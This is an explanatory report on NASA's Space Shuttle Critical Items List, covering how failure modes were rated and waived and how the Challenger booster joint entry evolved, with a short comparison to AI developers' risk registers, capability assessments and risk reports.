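# NASA's Shuttle Critical Items List Compared with AI Risk Registers

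## How NASA listed critical failures and accepted them

The Critical Items List (CIL) was NASA's record of Space Shuttle hardware that could fail in ways the agency's design rules did not allow, including ways that would destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. Each entry named a part, described one way it could fail, and gave a written argument for flying with it anyway. The solid rocket booster joint that failed on January 28, 1986, destroying the shuttle Challenger, had been on the list for years.

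Like NASA, companies that develop AI systems have to decide whether to go ahead with machines whose dangers they only partly know. NASA recorded such dangers in its Critical Items List, while AI companies use capability assessments, risk reports and, less often in public, risk registers. How well the two practices compare depends on whether an AI system's hazards can be divided into separate items, as a spacecraft's were. This report describes NASA's procedure first because an entry on the list is hard to interpret without knowing the steps that produced it.

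Most public knowledge of the procedure comes from audits after the Challenger accident. The fullest account is the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), by a committee that spent 14 months checking NASA's review of its own safety analyses. In June 1986, NASA also hired the McDonnell Douglas Astronautics Company to repeat the failure analysis of the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew, without relying on the existing results.

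### From a part to its worst effect

The list came from a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a part-by-part study of how each item can fail and what the worst result would be. The contractor for each of the shuttle's four main elements (orbiter, main engines, solid rocket boosters and external tank) analyzed its own hardware. The study covered all flight hardware and the ground equipment that connected to it at the launch site. It left out software, the vehicle's primary structure and, until the rules changed in 1986, pressure vessels.

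The analyst began by dividing a system into functional units, which are pieces of hardware with a job to do. According to *FMEA/CIL Assessment Final Report* (Hinsdale, 1988), the McDonnell Douglas team wrote down a subsystem's purpose and components, drew diagrams that broke the subsystem into major assemblies and then single components, and built a matrix of the ways each component could fail.

A failure mode is one way a part can fail. A valve may fail to open, fail to stay open, or leak, and each is a separate mode with its own causes and consequences. For each mode, the analyst traced the effects on the subsystem, then on the mission, and finally on the crew and vehicle. If several outcomes were possible, the analyst used the worst one.

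The McDonnell Douglas team's most important finding concerned a push button. The crew used the autopilot during the descent from orbit and switched it off by hand before landing. Two buttons engaged it, and if either stuck closed, the crew could not permanently disengage the autopilot, which would then try to land the orbiter itself. An automatic landing needed a microwave guidance system on the ground, which daytime landings did not require and which had been unavailable on four of the previous seven missions. Without it, the orbiter would miss the runway. A stuck button therefore belonged in the most serious category, but NASA had missed it in its own analysis. A NASA board told the contractor to add the failure mode to the list and to change the software to bypass a stuck switch.

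The analysis considered only the consequences of a failure. The National Research Council points out that tracing a failure to its worst effect does not show how likely the failure is, or how likely it is to cause that effect once it happens. A part that engineers never expected to break could receive the same rating as a part with a history of problems.

### The ratings and the fail-safe requirement

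The worst effect determined the item's criticality rating:

| Rating | Worst effect of the failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of life or vehicle |
| 1R | Redundant hardware: loss of life or vehicle if all of it fails |
| 2 | Loss of mission |
| 2R | Redundant hardware: loss of mission if all of it fails |
| 3 | Any other effect |
| 1S | Ground support equipment only: a safety or monitoring system does not work when needed, which could allow loss of life or vehicle |
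| 2S | Ground support equipment only: loss of a vehicle system |

Each item on the orbiter had two ratings. Functional criticality measured the effect of losing a function and all its backups. Hardware criticality measured the direct effect of the single failure under study, with the backups still working. The stuck autopilot button had no backup, so it was rated 1 for both. A component with plenty of backup could be rated 1R (essential to life) for function and 3 (nonessential) for hardware.

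The ratings depended on what the analyst counted as a backup. Hinsdale gives the example of a drain on the orbiter's water supply that had a quick-disconnect coupling and a cap. Rockwell International, the orbiter's builder, reasoned that a failure there would disable one of the vehicle's cooling systems, treated the radiators and an ammonia boiler as the backups to that system, and rated the failure as a possible loss of life. McDonnell Douglas treated the coupling and the cap as each other's backup, considered only the loss of the one cooling system, and rated the failure as a loss of mission. NASA's instructions did not make clear which reading was right. The McDonnell Douglas team accepted Rockwell's more severe ratings where it could not decipher the rules, but warned that the broad reading would fill the list with less important failures and draw attention away from the serious ones.

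The shuttle's robot arm often worked within two feet of the orbiter or an astronaut, and the software specification allowed it two feet to stop after a malfunction. McDonnell Douglas proposed raising 69 failure modes involving uncommanded motion to Criticality 1. The board rejected the proposal, and the McDonnell Douglas team later withdrew it because they could not prove conclusively that the threat existed. At least in this dispute, the burden of proof was on the people who thought the arm was more dangerous.

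A rating became a matter for management because of a design requirement. NASA's program management required the redundancy of all flight subsystems, with specific exceptions, to be "no less than fail-safe", meaning that a system could lose a component and still leave the crew and vehicle safe. A second requirement was that crews and technicians be able to verify the status of redundant systems on the ground between flights and, as far as possible, in flight. The Critical Items List was formally the list of hardware that did not meet these requirements. A Criticality 1 item failed the first by definition, because a single failure could destroy the vehicle. It was less obvious whether redundant hardware belonged on the list, and NASA used three checks to decide.

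### The three redundancy screens

NASA's instructions for preparing the analysis and the list carried the number NSTS 22206 and dated from September 1986. Traves (1986), in *Assessment of the FMEA/CIL Instructions and Ground Rules*, reviewed them for McDonnell Douglas and quotes the screens, which the instructions word as conditions for failing:

- Screen A: "The redundant elements are not capable of checkout during the normal mission turnaround sequence."
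- Screen B: "Loss of a redundant element is not readily detectable by the flight crew."
- Screen C: "All redundant elements can be lost by a single credible cause or event", with contamination and explosion as the examples.

A backup offers no protection if it broke on an earlier flight and no one could test it, if it breaks in flight and no one notices, or if whatever disables the primary unit also disables the backup.

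In practice, an item rated 1R for function and 3 for hardware did not appear on the list if it passed all three screens, although the National Research Council describes the list as everything rated 1, 1R, 2 or 2R. Such an item needed no written justification or waiver, and senior program managers did not review it. Traves objected and recommended that nobody drop a life-critical item from the list without the approval of the program's change board.

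He also found the wording of the screens weak. "Capable of checkout" let an item pass if a test was possible, even if no one ever performed it. The instructions told analysts not to consider fire as a single cause under Screen C, though fire is surely as credible as an explosion. They also exempted mechanical linkages from Screen B, along with standby backups, which sit idle until the main unit fails. Each of these drafting flaws could let a part pass on paper with a backup that might not be there.

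Marshall Space Flight Center's *Identification, Control, and Management of Critical Items Lists* (1995) describes a later, routine review of the redesigned solid rocket motor used in the boosters. Two of the nozzle joints were rated 1R because they had both a primary and a secondary seal. The specifications required rework of any defect 3 mils (thousandths of an inch) deep on the primary sealing surfaces but allowed defects of up to 50 mils on the secondary ones. A seal on a surface that rough could not serve as a backup, so the analysis concluded that the correct rating was Criticality 1.

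### The retention rationale and the waiver

An item on the list had to go back to the designers, who were supposed to remove the failure mode or bring the hardware up to the requirement. According to Marshall Space Flight Center, NASA's general policy allowed a single failure point to stay in a design only if technology, operations or cost prevented engineers from removing it. The exception for cost was broad. If the item stayed, the engineers wrote an argument for keeping it, called a retention rationale.

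The rationale had a fixed set of parts. The design part described the features and margins that made the failure less likely. The test part listed the specific tests that would detect the failure's causes, and the inspection part gave the methods for catching flaws during manufacture and assembly. Failure history covered earlier failures and the corrective action that followed. Operational use covered flight rules, crew procedures and emergency measures that could prevent the failure or reduce its effect. Rockwell's older instructions for the orbiter called for only the first four parts, as Traves notes, and the 1986 instructions added operational use.

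The rationale went to management with a request for a waiver, which is formal permission to fly without meeting a stated requirement. The Configuration Control Board for the shuttle element concerned, at the NASA center that managed that element, considered the request first. Two higher boards, the Program Requirements Control Boards for the shuttle program and at NASA Headquarters, then met together to review entries on the list. After Challenger, the director of the shuttle program had to give the final signature. The boards then issued a directive that recorded the waivers and assigned any follow-up work. Any later change to the list needed the director's approval.

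An approved waiver was supposed to support the decision to accept the risk and ensure that maintenance, tests and inspections kept the chance of failure low. The second purpose gave the list a practical use, because someone had to perform any test named in a waiver's rationale. The first drew sharper criticism from the National Research Council, which found the decisions subjective, with few formal criteria for granting or refusing a waiver. It judged that the rationales were biased toward proving the design safe, sometimes ignoring significant evidence to the contrary, and it saw little effort to find creative ways of eliminating the failure modes. The council's committee, which had examined the main engines and boosters in detail, still had a favorable general impression of NASA's work.

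A design change or a run of small failures could also invalidate a rationale that had been sound when its author signed it a few years earlier, and Traves reports that engineers often did not keep the entries up to date.

### Two entries, field by field

The National Research Council reproduces an entry from the orbiter's list dated February 9, 1982. The item is the main landing gear strut, which consists of the inner and outer cylinders and the other load-carrying members. Each orbiter had two, left and right. The strut absorbs the energy of touchdown by forcing hydraulic fluid through an orifice, and dry nitrogen acts as a spring that returns the moving parts to their extended position.

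The failure mode is structural failure, and the form lists its effects at four levels. The subsystem loses its function. The effect on neighboring systems and on the mission is "none", presumably because the mission is nearly over when the wheels touch the runway. The effect on the crew and vehicle is probable loss of the vehicle if the gear fails on landing. The strut has no backup, so it is a Criticality 1 for both function and hardware, and all three screens are marked "N/A".

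The retention rationale fills the rest of the page:

- **Design.** Under the worst loading, the gear can take one landing at a gross weight of 207,000 pounds and a sink speed of 9.6 feet per second without any structural member yielding.
- **Test.** The manufacturer ran fatigue tests equivalent to the life of the gear, with a factor of 4.0, and static load tests that assumed a vehicle weight of 227,000 pounds.
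- **Inspection.** Technicians look for damage between flights and use non-destructive methods on suspect areas. Inspectors at the manufacturer check the raw material, the coating and plating, and the surfaces for defects.
- **Failure history.** In drop tests the outer gland nut failed, and the manufacturer redesigned it in steel. It also redesigned a ring and replaced another part with one of solid aluminum bronze.

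This entry is strong because it gives numbers that another engineer could check and describes both a failure and its repair. It does not estimate how often a strut might break or explain what the crew should do if one did.

The second entry comes from the list for the solid rocket boosters (SRBs) and was written 19 years after the first. *SRB Critical Items List* (Hoskins and Finnegan, 2001) analyzes a fuel isolation valve in the thrust vector control system, which steers the booster by swiveling its nozzle. The booster had two such valves, in systems A and B, and both had to stay open while it fired. The failure mode is "fail to remain open", and the four possible causes are an open electrical circuit, a loose connector, a failed solenoid, and contamination.

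If both valves close, the booster loses its steering and the vehicle breaks up. If only one closes, the other system keeps working and the flight is unaffected, so the rating is 1R. The form lists boost as the critical phase and the reaction time as "seconds".

The valve passes the first screen because the vendor tests each unit before delivery, and it passes the second because instruments measure the position of both valves. It fails the third because dirt could close both valves at once, which would make the two systems no safer than one.

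Much of the retention rationale addresses that problem. Technicians verify the cleanliness and composition of the nitrogen, helium and hydrazine fuel before any of them enters flight hardware. The valve's maker inspects every surface that touches hydrazine and must be clean, and a representative of the booster contractor confirms the result. Other measures address the remaining causes. For instance, the design keeps the electrical circuits apart from the hydrazine, and the maker tests the valve for a minimum life of 20 cycles, though it flies only once. Hoskins and Finnegan put the relevant cause in brackets after nearly every measure, so readers can check the coverage. There are small gaps. No measure is labeled specifically for the solenoid, although many are labeled "all failure causes", and one design measure is labeled "material defect", which is not among the four causes at the top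 of the form.

The last two parts contain little information. The failure history is a single line directing the reader to NASA's database of problem reports, whereas the landing gear entry described a broken nut and its replacement. The operational use section reads "not applicable to this failure mode". A crew may have been unable to do anything with only seconds to react. The missing history is harder to excuse, because a board member with only these three sheets could not have learned whether such a valve had ever failed.

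### Hazard analysis and accepted risk

Engineers call an FMEA a bottom-up method because it starts with a part and traces the effects of its failure upward through the system. It covers one broken part at a time. Many accidents begin in other ways, such as when a technician skips a step, a crew throws two switches in the wrong order, or two unrelated faults coincide.

NASA covered these cases with hazard analysis, a top-down method. The analyst starts from a dangerous condition, such as a fire or a collision, and works back to its possible causes. Marshall Space Flight Center describes using fault trees for this, which are diagrams that branch down from an unwanted event through the combinations of causes behind it. It adds that hazard analysis dealt with human error and with multiple unrelated failures, which the FMEA's rules excluded. One type of hazard analysis, sneak analysis, looked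 for latent conditions that could cause trouble even when every part worked.

The safety offices at the NASA centers ran hazard analyses, drawing on the Critical Items List, design reviews, crew procedures and reports of anomalies in flight. Each hazard received one of three labels. It was "eliminated" if its source was gone, and "controlled" if a design change, a warning device, a new procedure or a limit on operations held it in check. A hazard that NASA could not feasibly eliminate or control became an "accepted risk", which the project and program boards and their chairmen had to approve. Before each flight, the safety office gathered the results in a Mission Safety Assessment.

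The two methods were meant to complement each other, with the failure analysis feeding the broader hazard analysis. The National Research Council found the connection weak. Information flowed only from the list into the hazard analyses, and in practice the list and its rationales dominated decisions to grant waivers. Both methods missed some dangers. For example, technicians at Kennedy Space Center had started removing parts from one shuttle to supply another, which gave them extra chances to damage something, but neither analysis treated the practice as a source of failure.

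### The records that AI developers keep

A risk register is the closest thing in layout to the Critical Items List. It is a table of identified risks that an organization keeps up to date, with one row per risk. The columns usually include a description, a likelihood and a severity (or one combined rating), an owner (the person answerable for the risk), a treatment (what the organization will do about it) and a status. The two shuttle entries have no likelihood column, and they name the people who prepared and approved the analysis but no continuing owner.

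The other AI records start from what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, for example in helping someone build a weapon, at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. A capability assessment is the tests and judgement the developer uses to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. The developer publishes a system card with the model to report its tests, safeguards and risk judgements. A risk report is the developer's written argument about how much risk remains from its models. It is the closest of these records in purpose to the retention rationale, but it covers a model or a group of models, while NASA's engineers had to justify one failure of one part.

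## The booster joint entry, 1980 to 1986

In November 1980 NASA gave a 1R rating to the joints between the segments of the solid rocket boosters because it believed each joint had a working backup seal. In December 1982 it dropped that view and changed the rating to Criticality 1, and in March 1983 a headquarters official signed a waiver. The shuttle flew 19 missions under the waiver before one of the joints failed. The main account of the entry's history is the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published in June 1986.

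### Why the joint opened

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. The lower rim of one case (the tang) slid between the two legs of the upper rim of the case below (the clevis), and 177 steel pins locked the two together. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches thick, ran around the joint in grooves in the clevis. Putty filled the gap on the inner side and was supposed to keep the burning gas, at about 5,800°F, away from the rubber. At ignition, pressure would push the first ring (the primary) into the gap between tang and clevis and seal it. If the primary leaked, the secondary ring was meant to seal the joint the same way.

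Morton Thiokol, which built the motors, had first proposed two different kinds of seal, because each would depend on different manufacturing tolerances and respond differently during assembly. With NASA's agreement, it later switched to two seals of the same kind, which made the motor easier to assemble but also made it easier for a single movement of the metal to loosen both seals.

The metal at the joint did move when the case was pressurized. *Casing Joint Design*, a chapter of a House of Representatives committee's 1986 report on the accident, compares the case to a frozen can of soda. The middle of the can swells while the stiffer ends hold their shape, so the wall near each end tilts. In the booster, this tilt, which NASA called joint rotation, widened the gap between the tang and the O-rings just when the rings had to fill it.

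Thiokol's analysis had predicted that pressure would close the gap. In 1977, engineers used water to pressurize a case to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor and found that the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches. Thiokol doubted that this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" and recommended redesigning the tang. In January 1979 he drafted a memo, signed by his branch chief, John Miller, warning that the secondary ring could lose contact with its sealing surface. The Rogers Commission found no reply to the memo. In another memo, in June 1980, Miller reported test data showing that the secondary ring could come loose at about 40 percent of operating pressure, and noted that nobody had tested the motor in that condition.

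### The 1R rating and its text

The 40 percent figure went into the Critical Items List five months later. The original entry, which the Rogers Commission reproduces, is dated November 24, 1980, and rates the joint 1R. According to the entry, no one could verify the secondary O-ring as a backup above about 40 percent of the maximum expected pressure, because joint rotation caused it to lose compression. "It is not known if the secondary O-ring would successfully reseal" if the primary failed after that point.

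A motor reached full pressure in about 0.65 seconds and burned for about two minutes, so the doubt applied to nearly the whole firing. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program at the time of the accident, told the Commission that he would have classified the joint as Criticality 1 based on this wording.

NASA's reviewers had not agreed that the joint needed a backup. In 1980 a committee checking the shuttle's readiness to fly recorded, based on a telephone call, that the second ring was mainly for testing the first and that "redundancy is not a requirement." George Hardy, Marshall's former booster project manager, testified that this was "totally foreign" to him, because redundancy was the design requirement. The committee also asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including a burst test with one ring removed. NASA answered that its existing and planned tests were sufficient, and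 in September the committee found the motor's certification satisfactory.

The joint kept its 1R rating through the first five flights. After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, almost a fifth of its thickness. This was the deepest damage ever found on a recovered booster to a primary ring in a field joint (a joint assembled at the launch site). No one mentioned the damage at the headquarters readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall did not log it in its problem-tracking system.

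### Criticality 1 and the waiver

Tests in 1982 finally persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray was right about the secondary ring. On December 17, 1982, Marshall reissued the entry as Criticality 1. The entry listed the effect of a leak as loss of the mission, vehicle and crew, because hot gas would burn through the metal and probably burst the case.

The new form still did not present a single failure clearly. The line for failure mode and causes, as the Rogers Commission reproduces it, lists two possible causes of a leak, failure of both O-rings or failure of the primary and the O-ring that seals the leak check port. Technicians tested the two rings through this port, a small opening between them, and gas that got past the primary could escape through it if its seal failed, without reaching the secondary. Both causes required two seals to fail, which is what a 1R rating describes. Only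 a note below that line classed a leak of the primary ring as a single-failure point, because the secondary might not hold once the joint had rotated.

The Marshall board that controlled changes to the boosters approved the new rating on January 21, 1983, and sent it to the shuttle program office in Houston. According to the Rogers Commission, Lawrence Mulloy chaired the board. He testified that he had joined the booster program only the previous November. A Criticality 1 joint did not meet the fail-safe requirement, so the program needed a waiver. L. Michael Weeks, a senior official for space flight at NASA Headquarters, signed the waiver on March 28. The staff had handled it outside the formal control board, although representatives of the board signed it.

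STS-6, the sixth shuttle mission, lifted off a week later, on April 4. Aldrich and Richard Kohrs, a colleague who had worked on the waiver review, told the Commission that NASA approved the waiver so that STS-6 could fly. Weeks denied any connection. He said he had signed because of the 1980 committee's review, and that people in the program thought the booster was "probably one of the least worrisome things we had". The committee had, however, asked for more tests of the joint.

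STS-6 was also the first flight with a lighter motor case. *Casing Joint Design* explains that the case's thinner steel walls made joint rotation worse. From STS-8 onward, a more powerful version of the motor raised the internal pressure and widened the gap further. NASA waived the requirement for a backup seal while it was making these changes, which put more strain on the joint.

### The argument for keeping the joint

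According to the entry's retention rationale, the gap might, "in some cases", open far enough for the secondary ring to lose compression. The rationale therefore had to justify flying in the "simplex mode", with only the primary ring sealing the joint. Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the supporting paper on December 1, 1982. Most of the argument relied on tests of the case and seals, the motors already fired, and the record of an older rocket.

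**The Titan III record.** The entry described the joint as "basically the same" as the one on the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which had a single O-ring. According to the National Research Council, the rationale also cited 1,076 successful tests of Titan joints. These tests were the most relevant evidence for relying on a single seal, but differences between the joints made them less persuasive. On the Titan, the insulation of adjoining cases fitted tightly together, and the O-ring was not meant to bear the main force of the combustion pressure. The shuttle's O-rings did bear it, with only putty in front of them. The shuttle's tang was also longer, to make room for the second ring, and bent more easily under pressure. The council found that the rationale did not mention the differences in insulation and ring pressure, or that Titan rings had eroded too.

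In March 1984 George Morefield, chief engineer of United Space Boosters, wrote to Mulloy that Titan had flown more than a thousand joints without a failure. But he thought a failure was more likely on the shuttle, especially since its secondary seal might occasionally "not be totally effective".

The rationale reported no failures in three qualification motors, five development motors and ten flight motors. It also reported no leakage in eight static firings, in which the motor was held in place on the ground, and five shuttle flights. Both statements cover the same 18 motors, because the eight static firings used the qualification and development motors, and each of the five flights used two boosters.

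The record of flights and test firings was also weaker than the totals suggest. The fourth flight's boosters sank at sea, so nobody could inspect their joints. The second flight had produced the 0.053-inch erosion, which the council says the rationale omitted. Thiokol fired its static test motors lying on their sides, although shuttle boosters stand upright, and no rule required it to set up qualification motors as they would be in flight. The firings showed that the joint had not yet failed catastrophically, but they revealed little about its safety margin.

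McIntosh also cited burst tests, in which engineers filled a case with water under high pressure. The tests showed that the steel was strong enough, but they had also first revealed joint rotation. The 1980 committee noted that in one burst test an O-ring "failed by extrusion and leaked", meaning that pressure had forced the rubber into the gap. The council found no mention of a burst-test failure in the rationale.

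After assembly, technicians checked the joint for leaks by pumping gas through the port between the two rings to see whether the pressure held. The check could reveal a missing or damaged ring, but it was poor evidence that the primary ring would seal in flight. The test pressure pushed the primary ring inward, while the motor's gas would push it outward, so at ignition the ring had to slide across its groove before it could seal. The putty could also hold the test pressure by itself and hide a faulty primary ring.

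NASA and Thiokol later raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, enough to blow through the putty and expose a bad seal. The test, which supported the waiver, left holes in the putty that gave hot gas a path to the ring. Mulloy acknowledged to the Commission that the test was one cause of the holes and that the holes were the main cause of erosion.

The entry stated that tests had shown the gap to be well within the limits for the primary O-ring to seal safely. McIntosh, who wrote most of the case for flying without a backup seal, believed that the secondary O-ring would also work. He cited an early test of the lightweight case in which the joint moved only 0.030 inches, and concluded that the movement "will not unseat the secondary O-ring at operating pressures." If he was right, the joint deserved its old rating of 1R, for a joint with a backup seal, and there was no need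 to justify flying with only one. When a Commission interviewer asked what it would have taken to restore the 1R, McIntosh said he had thought the joint "was already 1R". He then agreed that he knew the rating was 1 and had been hoping for 1R.

### The managers' defense

Several managers believed the same. Judson Lovingood, of Marshall's booster management, told the Commission that the joint lost its backup only if the parts on both sides happened to be at the unfavorable ends of their permitted dimensions (a bad "stackup"), and even then not until about 170 milliseconds after ignition. Hardy and Mulloy also believed that the secondary seal worked except with worst-case tolerances.

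Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program when it approved the waiver, said he had assumed "there really would be redundancy most of the time". To him, dropping the R meant only that the backup could not be guaranteed in every case. William Rogers, the Commission's chairman, told him this sounded "almost contradictory".

Lunney's account of the rating is correct but incomplete. NASA rated hardware by its worst case, so a backup that failed only occasionally could still leave an item at Criticality 1. The entry also gives him some support with the phrase "in some cases" and the statement that full redundancy existed at the moment of initial pressurization. In the same revision that made the rating more severe, NASA softened the 1980 text, which had stated without qualification that joint rotation "causes the secondary O-ring to lose compression as a seal."

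But the entry does not specify which cases it means or how common they were. The Commission found no mention of worst-case tolerances as a condition in either the entry or the waiver. A board member reading the documents could not have learned that the managers expected a working backup on most flights, so could not have asked for the measurements behind that belief. Marshall's own engineers disputed those measurements. Ray and Miller disagreed with Thiokol's calculation of how far the joint opened, and the two sides eventually agreed on a "referee" test but had not completed it before the accident.

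Thiokol's later analysis also undercut the managers' defense. In August 1985, the company told Marshall that the secondary ring would very probably hold if the primary failed in the first 170 milliseconds. The chance of it holding fell between 170 and 330 milliseconds and was slight from then until 600 milliseconds. Thiokol attributed this to the ring's slow response as the metal moved away from it. The company did not make the finding conditional on an unlucky match of parts, so the backup was expected to be unreliable after the first third of a second.

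The managers' best remaining argument was that a backup mattered most at ignition. Thiokol saw no reason to expect a primary ring to fail after it had seated and the pressure had leveled off. Irving Davids, who managed the booster program at NASA Headquarters, made the same point in a July 1985 memo that called the ignition cycle "the most critical time". On Challenger, though, smoke appeared at the faulty joint at ignition. According to the House committee, the cold had probably made the primary ring too stiff to seat, and joint rotation or ice had probably dislodged the secondary. If so, both seals failed during the brief period when, according to the entry, the joint was fully redundant.

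The belief in a backup also affected decisions to fly. In February 1985, after the worst O-ring damage so far in the field joints, the one-page summary for the headquarters readiness review called the problem an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy". The joint had officially been rated as non-redundant for more than two years. The Commission also found that several documents tracking the erosion, at both Thiokol and Marshall, still listed the field joint as 1R long after the change. Some Thiokol staff said nobody had told them about the new rating, but the Commission concluded from signatures and distribution lists that company officials had received the documents and taken part in the change.

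### Evidence that never reached the entry

The case for a single seal depended on the primary ring, and the evidence that this ring would seal grew weaker. The Commission's flight-by-flight table shows erosion or "blow-by" (hot gas passing a ring before it seals) in the field joints on five of the 19 flights between the waiver and the accident. On a sixth flight, the primary ring in one field joint showed signs of heating. The flight of January 1985 damaged two field joints, and in one of them heat reached the secondary ring for the first time. The council found none of this in the retention rationale, because nobody had updated it.

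By then, NASA was relying on a different argument. After erosion reappeared in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory ring had held pressure with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted further erosion on the strength of that margin of about 5 percent. The reasoning appeared in readiness briefings and a problem report, but the entry kept its argument from 1982. In April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which Mulloy then waived for each flight. The nozzle joint had a different design, but the result should have cast doubt on the calculation for both joints.

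The entry also did not mention temperature. In 1982 and 1983, engineers analyzing the backup seal considered the dimensions of the metal but not how quickly cold rubber would spring back. Thiokol tested this in 1985 by squeezing an O-ring between metal plates, then pulling them apart at about the speed at which the joint opened. At 100°F, the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The House committee's consultants had serious questions about how well this bench test represented a real joint.

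Joint damage was also more common on colder flights. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had some heat damage or blow-by in the field joints, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol made that comparison before the accident, although Thiokol's engineers used the bench results on the eve of the launch to argue against flying in the cold. According to the National Research Council, the omission of temperature from the rationale implied that no data suggested a temperature problem. When the entry didn't mention a danger, a manager reading it could not tell whether engineers had looked for it and found nothing or had never looked.

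### A written warning without a redesign

Before the accident, the entry named the joint that leaked, explained why the second seal might not stop the leak, and gave the result as the loss of the vehicle and crew. It was wrong about one step. It predicted that the motor case would probably burst, but on Challenger the escaping flame burned through the neighboring hydrogen tank. The House committee cited the reasons in the December 1982 entry when it described the failure of the secondary ring. The form was already an exhibit at the Rogers Commission's hearing of February 10, 1986, 13 days after the accident, and that week the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that NASA had waived the requirement for a backup.

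Before the accident, many of the people who needed to know about the seal problem did not. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told the Commission that if he had known in 1982 that the seal was not redundant, he would have insisted on starting a design change at once. John Young, the head of the astronaut office, called it "the secret seal". In August 1985, Marshall drafted a memo, apparently never sent, replying to headquarters staff who had asked when the problem with the secondary ring entered the list. The staff had not known that the ring might fail to seat, even though a headquarters official had signed the waiver more than two years earlier.

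The waiver removed the requirement that should have forced a redesign of the joint. NASA was developing a remedy for a planned filament-wound motor case. Davids's memo describes this "capture feature", which would stop the secondary seal from lifting. The steel cases in service did not have it.

O-ring erosion later created pressure to fix the steel joint. On August 19, 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall told NASA Headquarters that the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint was "most critical". They wanted to reduce joint rotation as soon as possible, but advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed a leak check at 200 pounds per square inch and met conditions for cleanliness and O-ring squeeze. Thiokol set up a task force the next day and soon submitted 43 possible designs for the field joint. In October, a Thiokol manager began a progress report with "HELP!"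 and complained that the team was "constantly being delayed by every possible means." Challenger's boosters still had the old joint when it was launched in January 1986.

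## The full list after Challenger and at the loss of Columbia

The booster joint was one entry among thousands, and after the accident NASA had to check the others. In March 1986 it told every shuttle project to repeat the failure analysis behind its critical items. The program director said the purpose was "to affirm the completeness and accuracy" of the analyses and the list. Projects had to resubmit each Criticality 1 and 1R item for a new waiver, along with any item that was new or whose rating had changed. If the review did not support keeping an item, the project had to redesign it and qualify it for flight.

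The National Research Council, which audited the work, reports that each project and its main contractor usually did two separate reviews. A company with no other work on that hardware did another review in parallel. McDonnell Douglas checked Rockwell's orbiter, Rockwell checked Martin Marietta's external tank, and Martin Marietta checked the boosters and the main engines.

### Why the count doubled

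Before the Challenger accident, the list contained 2,369 Criticality 1 and 1R items. By November 1987 NASA estimated the number at 4,686, and its program control board had approved 2,148 of them. The count for the main engines' turbomachinery, the high-speed pumps that feed them propellant, rose from 8 to 67.

The list grew because NASA had changed the rules for what went on it, not because the shuttle had become twice as dangerous in under two years. The new instructions told analysts to study each component individually, even where a unit contained several identical ones. If a pump had a dozen identical blades, any of which could break and wreck the engine, analysts might have written one entry for them under the old practice and a dozen under the new one. The instructions also covered pressure vessels (tanks that hold gas or liquid under pressure), which the old rules had left out.

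According to the National Research Council, part of the increase came from the re-examination, which found failure modes that analysts had missed earlier or that past design changes had introduced. The council does not separate this part from the effect of the new rules, so its figures do not show how many of the roughly 2,300 extra items were newly discovered dangers.

Flights were about to resume with more life-critical items than before the accident, and NASA would have waived its requirements for all of them. The council worried that the public would unfairly conclude from the total that safety had declined, when NASA had made real improvements since the accident. Such a total depends heavily on how finely analysts divide the hardware. It can indicate how much work the boards face, but it is a poor measure of how likely the vehicle is to be lost.

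### What the longer list still left out

The longer list was still incomplete. It had no entry for the stuck autopilot button, so rechecking the existing entries could not have revealed that failure. The McDonnell Douglas team found it by analyzing the hardware afresh.

Independent analysis also produced claims that did not hold up under review. For example, the team proposed 69 robot-arm failure modes for Criticality 1 and later withdrew them. That was more than the entire new count for the engines' turbomachinery. The size of the list therefore depended on the outcome of such disputes as well as on the counting rules.

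The analysis still excluded software and the vehicle's primary structure, which carries the main loads in flight. NASA left the structure out because it believed the safety margin was adequate, but the National Research Council questioned whether anyone had proved this. NASA was still working on a new study of the loads. The council urged it to finish quickly and to fit permanent instruments to at least the next full-scale vehicle to fly, so that engineers could check the calculated loads against real ones. Because the structure was not on the list, nobody had to write down the argument that it was strong enough or defend that argument before a board, as they would have for a listed part.

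The council also found that NASA's safety analyses concentrated on single failures and their worst effects, and gave much less attention to combinations of failures in different parts of the shuttle. It recommended a top-down analysis of the whole vehicle to find gaps between the part-by-part studies, and wanted analysts to count human error among the causes of a failure mode.

### Whether every critical item deserved equal attention

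NASA's instructions treated all Criticality 1 and 1R items alike. Its managers tended to argue that every such item was, by definition, equally catastrophic and so deserved equal treatment. The items got equal attention in the reviews that the National Research Council audited.

The council thought this policy could make the shuttle less safe, because senior managers had limited time and could spend it on failures that would almost certainly never happen instead of ones that might. It wanted NASA to consider, for each item, how likely the part was to fail and how likely that failure was to cause the worst effect. NASA defined risk as the "chance" of a loss but acknowledged that nobody formally estimated those chances.

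The council's evidence from flight concerned the second likelihood. Before the Challenger accident, the orbiter had 56 Criticality 1 failures in flight, none of which produced the worst-case effect in the analysis. The shuttle had completed 24 flights by then, an average of more than two such failures per flight. The rating described the most harm a failure could do, but the usual result was much milder.

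The council supported its broader argument with an example from nuclear power. An analysis of a modern plant typically identifies several million sequences of events that could melt the core. Only 20 to 50 of them contribute significantly to the risk, and five to ten account for 90 percent of it. Analysts then study those few exhaustively for ways to reduce the risk. Nobody had done the equivalent calculation for the shuttle, so nobody knew whether its risk was concentrated in the same way. If it was, a board that gave equal time to 4,686 items would have spent nearly all of that time on items that added little to the risk.

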